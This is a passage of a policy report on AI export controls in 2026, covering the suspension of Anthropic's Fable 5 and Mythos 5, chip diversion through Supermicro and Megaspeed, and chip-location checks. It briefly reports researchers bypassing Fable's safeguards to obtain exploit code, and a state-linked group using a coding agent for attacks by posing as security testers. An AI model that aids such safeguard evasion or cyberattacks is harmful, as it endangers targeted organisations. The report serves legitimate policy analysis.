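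A foreign person is, broadly, an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. So a French engineer in San Francisco with a green card could use Fable, but a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not. A Californian company with a Chinese parent could also have used it, though its foreign staff could not. Inspur's Californian affiliate had benefited from a similar gap in the chip rules.

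The order also treated every foreign country alike, requiring a licence for a hospital in Toronto as well as for the Chinese army. Yet one of its two legal grounds was a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, and the other was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

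### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. That night, the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

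R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes how little a provider knows about its users. They register with an email address and a form that does not ask their nationality. The provider can also see an internet address, which suggests a location, but a cheap commercial service can disguise it. Even the true location would not have shown whether the order covered a user, because it included foreigners inside the United States. Nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

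Checking users' nationality is harder when a company buys access for thousands of employees, because the provider deals with the company and not with each employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore advised both developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of AI users.

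Anthropic could have checked users' passports, as some banks do, but it could not have set up those checks over a weekend. Even a good check would have left a large legal risk. If a provider has 100 million foreign users and its check catches 99.9 percent of them, 100,000 still get through, and giving each of them access could count as an unlicensed export.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so the loss was smaller than one might expect from that number. Still, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task.

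### Whom the order was meant to stop

Commerce did not publicly explain the order at first. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

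The immediate trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. It then found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also said that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

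Nationality is a poor proxy for either possible danger. An American criminal could use a trick for bypassing safeguards as well as a foreign one could, and Chinese intelligence officers would lie about who they were. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations by passing the work off as defensive security testing. A citizenship question on a registration form would not have kept that group out for long. The June order kept such users out only because Anthropic shut out everyone else too.

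The best closed models probably had capabilities worth denying them. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model that its developer had announced as a free download. Given 41 recent flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what those models could do if a user got past the safeguards completely. The Amazon technique seems to have fallen far short of doing that. The case for controlling Mythos itself is therefore stronger than the case for recalling Fable.

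### Whether access is an export

The order also depended on a doubtful reading of the law. Companies relied on three opinions, which BIS had published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau lacked it.

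For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch, because someone who sends a question to Fable never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on a great many of its answers. But under American rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

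Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answer might contain such information, for example about tools for cyberattacks. This would support controlling dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and translations, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

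Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### Restoring access

Mythos became available again before Fable, although Mythos was the more dangerous version. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable remained unavailable to everyone. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies.

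This letter replaced the nationality test with a system similar to the validated end user programme for chips. Anthropic no longer had to check each person's nationality, only whether the customer was on the list, and a customer such as a power grid operator already knows its own staff. This method works for a hundred institutions but would be useless for a consumer product. OpenAI reached a similar arrangement without an order. On the same day, at the government's request, it released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

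On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models. Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to extend access to Mythos among its wider group of American and foreign partners.

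Checks on nationality had not improved in those 18 days. Anthropic had instead trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing and to warn it quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security".

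### The allies' response

The Trump administration had objected to the Diffusion Rule's second tier, but its June order was harsher on allies because it treated no country better than China. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

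The cut-off also affected cyber defence. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given about 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost the two newer models, and Brussels opened talks with the White House about getting them back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners".

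At the G7 summit that week, French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He asked the United States to share its best models and promised more money for French AI in case it did not. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney also warned against relying on one supplier, saying it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

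Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argued that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or an overreaction, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. American customers also lost the models, which supports his view. But an ally that depends on a model for defence has to plan for losing it, whatever the US government's motive. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where Europe spent heavily on its own Galileo system because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis.

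### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

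Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The exemption for public technology is almost unavoidable, because a licensing rule cannot remove files that people around the world have already downloaded. New open releases are a harder problem, because published weights become available to every country and every kind of user at once. An official cannot approve a hospital and refuse a foreign army, and can only decide whether to allow publication at all. China already has experience reviewing models before release. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that developers had registered more than 700 models with China's internet regulator by the end of 2025, after security assessments.

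The exemption for online access is hard to reconcile with the aim of preventing misuse, since a foreign hacker can misuse a model through an API. It makes more sense if Beijing mainly wants to keep the underlying technology in China while its companies continue to sell services abroad, though foreign competitors could still try distillation.

### What a provider has to know

The measures differ most in how closely a provider has to identify the people using its model.

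| Measure | What the provider must establish | Ordinary use stopped |
|---|---|---|
| US control on weights, January 2025 | How much computing the training took, and who would receive a copy of the weights | None, as BIS never enforced it |
| US order of 12 June 2026 | Each user's citizenship or residence status, and where the model was going | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| US letter of 26 June 2026 | Whether a Mythos customer was on the approved list | Fable for everyone, and Mythos for anyone not on the list |
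| China's draft, October 2026 | Whether the technology is listed or already public, and whether the company is deploying it abroad | None through websites, apps or APIs |

The weight control and the Chinese draft largely would not affect ordinary users, so neither would do much to prevent the misuse that worried US officials in June, which involved what someone might do with the running model. A better identity check would help only partly, since a registered American user can still be malicious and most anonymous Brazilian users are just writing code.

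Anthropic's classifier screens requests rather than users, so it doesn't require checking nationality and applies equally to users in Ohio and Beijing. It is closer to an end-use control than anything BIS has implemented for chips. It also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the version it built to satisfy the government flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

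## Diversion through third countries and the checks meant to stop it

Nvidia loses track of many of its chips once it has sold them, whereas Anthropic can screen requests to its models because every request reaches computers it controls. A chip may pass through three or four companies before anyone switches it on, and Nvidia may have dealt only with the first. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that diversion probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer".

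### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will use them. It sells others to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Lenovo, or through distributors, which work through resellers and rarely deal with the final customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists only three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but the resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world.

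American rules can apply to every company in this chain:

| Company | Whom it usually deals with | When it breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Server makers, distributors and some large users | It exports without a licence it needs, or sells knowing that the buyer will divert the chips |
| Server maker | Distributors, resellers and data centers | The same, including for machines it ships from a factory abroad |
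| Distributor or reseller | Other resellers and data centers | It sells on to a forbidden place or buyer without a licence, even if it is a foreign company |
| Data center | Its suppliers, and the customers who rent its machines | It moves the machines or sells them on without a licence it needs |

Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" of the plan in the legal sense. The main responsibility for a diverted chip therefore often lies with a small foreign reseller, the kind of firm American authorities find hardest to reach. BIS can fine such a firm itself, but an arrest requires the Justice Department to secure an indictment and then extradition. Even tracing the firm's sales may require its records and its government's help.

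### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. One was a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, another was a sales manager there, and the third was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that a pass-through company received servers worth $2.5 billion and sent most of them on to China through other brokers.

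How much reached China is less clear. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, notes that the indictment explicitly puts only $510 million of servers in China, about a fifth of the total, all from April and May 2025. But prosecutors say the pass-through company could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers were diverted to China.

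The broker has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish the $2.5 billion figure or anyone else's guilt. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the co-founder denies the charges. He is awaiting trial, and the sales manager is a fugitive.

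On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added a Chinese electronics executive and tied the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. He is a fugitive. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, lists three conspiracy charges against him, with a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

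Prosecutors also allege a route through Japan, another allied country. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports their claim that the Supermicro co-founder told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A country rule covering only China would not have required a licence for the first leg of that journey, and anyone checking the buyer's name would have found a Japanese company.

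If the allegations are true, senior people on the selling side were helping the buyer, which exposes a weakness in any control that relies on the seller to investigate the buyer. Prosecutors also allege that the scheme deceived inspectors during a site visit. However, BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the pass-through company long before the charges became public.

### The Megaspeed case

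Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's servers and racks, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for.

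The gap is a reason to investigate but does not show where the processors went. Some may have been in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia had not visited, and Megaspeed may have lawfully sold others to companies outside China. Epoch AI treats press reports as weaker evidence than an indictment, so its range for the number diverted to China starts at zero.

Huang told senators that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside certain boxes during a site visit, and Nvidia then put the company on its "no sell" list (Forlini, 2026). Huang dated the listing to July 2025, but a joint statement from the Justice and Commerce Departments dated it to June, the month in which BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive (Department of Justice, 2026).

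Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware despite being on Nvidia's list. Bloomberg found that another $787 million worth arrived after the cut-off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of that may have come from earlier orders or other sellers. A manufacturer's private list does not bind the rest of the sales chain, whereas a listing by BIS does.

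It is also unclear how far Megaspeed was from Nvidia in that chain. Forlini says Nvidia sold to server makers, which then sold finished machines to Megaspeed. Epoch AI, citing earlier reporting, says the suppliers were Nvidia itself and Aivres, the Californian server maker partly owned by Inspur. If Nvidia sold directly to Megaspeed, the argument about a customer's customer's customer would not apply to those sales.

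The government's handling of the case is also disputed. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The New York Times reported that Commerce later halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). But Commerce and Justice say in their joint statement that Justice took the lead after the June inspection. Senior House Democrats have asked Commerce for documents that might settle the question (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*).

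Megaspeed says it cooperated with American inspections and takes export control law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company is not a defendant in the December indictment, and no court has found that it diverted anything. But prosecutors now allege that others diverted servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, some of which had ties to the Chinese military.

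They have not accused Nvidia either. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips but said the company had complied with export controls.

Renting the processors to Chinese customers would generally have been lawful if the machines had stayed in Malaysia. BIS changed this in November 2026. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the change the first policy response to the affair. The legality of earlier activity depends largely on whether the machines left Malaysia and who owned Megaspeed. Under the headquarters test, the most advanced chips would have required a licence if the company's ultimate parent was Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but this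 does not establish that it had a Chinese parent.

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the Supermicro case were different firms, and counted their chips separately. They may still be different firms, but the December indictment connects the two cases, so adding 50,000 missing processors to the Supermicro total could now count some of them twice.

### Ten ways to check a chip, its user and its use

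Avellar and Grunewald examine ten checks that they think BIS could have in place within about a year. They sort the checks by whether they verify where a chip is, who has it, or what it is doing.

| Check | What it verifies | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Location | High | Established | Invasive |
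| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Novel | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Location | High | Novel | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | User | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
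| Audits of those customer checks | User | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Comparing stated use with the customer's business | Use | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power rented out | Use | Medium | Novel | Relatively invasive |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured rates of detection. The three checks rated high all verify location, and no check on users or uses is rated above medium. An outsider can physically test where a chip is, but its real user may be hidden behind several companies, and mainly the people running it know what it is used for. After delivery, a government can therefore enforce a rule about countries more reliably than a rule about users.

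### Documents, customers and auditors

A document check traces each chip in a random sample on paper from the manufacturer to the final building. The checker compares the licence, invoice, shipping papers and warehouse receipts, looking for quantities, names or destinations that do not match. The check can show only that the documents are consistent, and a careful forger can produce consistent documents too.

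Such checks can still stop a lot of hardware. Morales (2026), in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, describes Taiwanese indictments over 64 servers worth $4 million to $5 million each. Authorities intercepted 56 of them because of problems with the documents, and the other eight got through. But 74 servers reached China in all, so authorities stopped fewer than half of the servers involved.

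Before a sale, the exporter, or a specialist firm working for it, checks the customer by searching company records for hidden owners and links to restricted parties. These checks can expose a shell company, but they cannot detect a later resale.

An exporter can also check whether an order fits the customer's business. In the Supermicro case, asking where the pass-through company would put its servers might have been enough, since prosecutors say it had far too little space for them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check low, and it would be less useful against a buyer like Megaspeed, a cloud company with large data centers and an obvious reason to buy many chips.

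Neither check helps much if the seller does not want to find problems. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose independent auditors, accredited by BIS, who could review an exporter's customer checks or inspect data centers. No accreditation system exists yet. One would have to deal with a familiar problem from financial auditing, where auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies they examine choose and pay them. The threat of losing accreditation would be the main deterrent.

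The audit of rented computing power is the only one of the ten that would directly examine the Malaysian sale from the start of this report. All 800 chips are in the right building and belong to the company that bought them. An auditor would find the Chinese internet company only by looking at how much computing power the Singapore owner provides to each customer. The auditor would find it harder to establish what that customer trains on the machines.

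### Inspections and random samples

An inspector at a data center compares the serial numbers on the machines with a list of what should be there. BIS often lacks a good list, because its licence and export records show how many chips sellers have shipped to a company but not how many have since broken or been lawfully resold. Data centers approved as validated end users are better documented, because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

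Video inspections are cheaper than site visits but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. An auditor can make faking harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions during a live tour.

All of these inspections can miss equipment kept somewhere inspectors don't visit. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities it knew about in Iraq and missed a secret weapons programme. Similarly, a visit to a Malaysian data center can confirm that the declared servers are present without finding any that went elsewhere.

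Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner would be unlikely to get a chip back from China in time. Data centers already replace faulty chips routinely. In one American research fleet of 1,056 processors, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year.

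A small random sample can detect large-scale diversion. Suppose 37 percent of a company's chips had left the country, the same share as the gap in Megaspeed's count. The chance that ten randomly chosen chips would all still be there is 0.63<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 percent. If only 1 percent of the chips had left, a sample of ten would include no missing chips about 90 percent of the time, and BIS would need to sample around 300 to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one.

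The calculation depends on choosing from a complete register of exported chips. An owner who supplied the list could leave out any missing chips. BIS has no such register, and building one that also covered resales between foreign companies would require cooperation that some governments may not give.

### Location from signal delay

The cheapest way to check many chips continuously is to time a signal. Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, which allows each to prove its identity. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

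maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows a distance of up to 100 kilometres.

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away. The reply could arrive after 3.1 milliseconds through a perfectly straight fibre. Real cables bend, and network equipment and the chip add time, so suppose it takes 8 milliseconds. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so the chip can be at most 200 × 8 ÷ 2, or 800 kilometres, away. China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or in any Chinese city farther north.

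The result does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 800 kilometres of Singapore. A second landmark server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that it is. If that server got a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of the city.

Some connections carry signals faster than ordinary fibre, so a cautious regulator could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The table gives both limits.

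| Round-trip time (milliseconds) | Maximum distance through ordinary fibre (km) | Absolute maximum (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 8 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

A fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is, but a reply that takes 40 milliseconds is nearly useless because the chip in the example could be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. The method therefore works only if the owner must produce a fast reply and BIS follows up when none arrives. It also needs landmark servers close to the chips, particularly near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a reply to a landmark server there would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond to rule out a location across the border.

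Avellar and Grunewald warn that operators can reroute their traffic to mislead a system that estimates location from typical internet speeds. Anyone who gained control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements. And because a chip cannot reply until it is installed and connected to a network, the method would reveal little about servers in unopened boxes like those at Megaspeed.

The researchers estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of three of the servers in the Taiwanese case. Engineers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software is optional, and smugglers have no reason to turn it on.

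### BIS's resources and the Chip Security Act

The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. That would have to cover licensing and enforcement for all dual-use goods, not just chips, and it is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case alone. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS is already struggling with a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the full request would not be enough. They favour methods that need few additional government staff, in which exporters and auditors do most of the checking and BIS officials investigate anomalies.

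The US government said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports inquiries in both countries and charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. These cases show that investigators can find large schemes, though often after the hardware has gone. They don't establish what share of diversion gets caught, and Epoch AI's assumptions about that share range from 10 to 80 percent.

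The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would direct the commerce secretary to require a location-verification mechanism in exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law when Avellar and Grunewald published their study that September. The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect and does not prescribe signal delay. Unlike Nvidia's optional software, a mandatory check would let BIS treat a chip's failure to report as a reason to investigate its owner.

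## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers and five countries

A location check like the one in the Chip Security Act would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips would be where they should be. Until November 2026, American export rules generally did not cover computing power that a chip's owner sold over a network.

### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion, a written interpretation of its rules, on grid and cloud computing. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. BIS treated an export as the sending of hardware, software code or technical information. Someone who rents a server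 sends it work and gets results back, but never receives the server.

The opinion mattered much more after October 2022, when a Chinese company could no longer buy an A100 without a licence but could still rent one. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company that rented access to A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies that want to get around the limits on physical exports.

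The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill that passed on 12 January 2026, would close this gap by letting BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, said that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" American controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

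BIS issued the rule in November without waiting for the Senate. The rule requires a licence for a chip if the seller knows that a data center will use it to supply Chinese companies, but it does not declare that renting out computing power is an export. The Wiley analysis therefore describes the old position as narrowed, not overturned.

This approach seems to leave out data centers in the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia isn't exported, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s there appears to be outside the rule. The House bill is meant to cover some access of this kind. In the meantime, American officials can at least get records more easily from an operator in Virginia than from one in Malaysia.

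### The threshold for remote access

The remote-access requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Indirect access also counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller. Officials judge applications case by case.

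The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict the training and running of advanced models. It fears they could help with weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

Exceeding the threshold of 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s (95 servers of eight chips each) but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s (42 servers). Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will apply to smaller and smaller installations as chips improve.

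A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of the largest AI developers. Running at 40 percent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, the chips perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. At that rate they would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. In 90 days they could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The threshold is therefore low for a rule about the most advanced training, but makes more sense for one that also covers running finished models.

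Using two buildings may not keep a company below the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The table shows how the threshold applies to several ways of supplying Chinese companies.

| Chips serving Chinese companies | Total TPP | Licence needed because of remote access |
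|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in one data center | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 H100s in one data center | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 400 B200s in one data center | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s in Portugal and 400 in Spain, not linked | 6.3 million at each | No |
| 400 H100s in Portugal and 400 in Spain, linked | 12.7 million | Yes |

Counting linked sites together restricts training more than it restricts running a model. Two unconnected sites are of little use for a single large training run, because their chips could not exchange results. But a company can run separate copies of a finished model in separate places. It could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unlinked data centers, for a total of 7,000, without exceeding the threshold at any of them. Officials might treat a deliberate split as evasion, but they would first have to discover that the same customer was behind all ten contracts.

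It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to the whole data center or to each customer. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in one building, their combined 900 exceed the threshold, although no company does so alone. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to the data center, while the rule's background section refers to access by "an entity". The safe course for the operator is to count all three companies together. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

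The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopping site displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, which runs TikTok and also trains language models. It will be hard to police because the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models.

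### Chips already in the racks

BIS also wanted to cover chips that had already left the United States. If a foreign data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change must get a licence.

Suppose a Portuguese data center bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to serve Portuguese banks, and in 2027 it rents 800 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The new use counts as a transfer within Portugal, even though the chips have not moved and the original seller did nothing wrong. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign machine does not exempt them, because BIS does not require a minimum share of American content for this control.

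Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule was published on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

That is an unusual penalty for lacking a required licence, probably because a data center that carries on as before has not exported, shipped or transferred anything, so it may not have broken the rule. BIS can still stop it from getting more chips, but that threat would worry only an operator that wants more.

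Lawyers may also contest what BIS says in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable assertions." An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion has reason to object if BIS now suggests that its business was unlawful all along.

### Easier to rent than to own

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as "further aligning" the controls on remote use with those on physical shipments. (The Trump administration now writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".) But officials still review applications differently under the two sets of controls.

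If Nvidia applied to ship B200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai, officials would start from a presumption of denial, but they would judge the application on its merits if the chips were going to a Portuguese data center that would rent them to the same company. Similarly, an application to ship H200s to the company's own subsidiary in Lisbon would face a presumption of denial, while one for an independent data center next door would not, even if the subsidiary were its only customer.

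This difference can reasonably be defended because an independent data center operator can cut off a Chinese tenant and may let inspectors in when a Chinese owner would not. But a Chinese company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own, and it keeps the model when the lease ends. How much the rule restricts Chinese developers will therefore depend on how many licences BIS grants, and its H200 approvals suggest that it can be generous when it reviews applications case by case.

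### Why these five countries

The rule's other main requirement is that exporters get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. This applies to orders of any size, and to buyers with no Chinese customers. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

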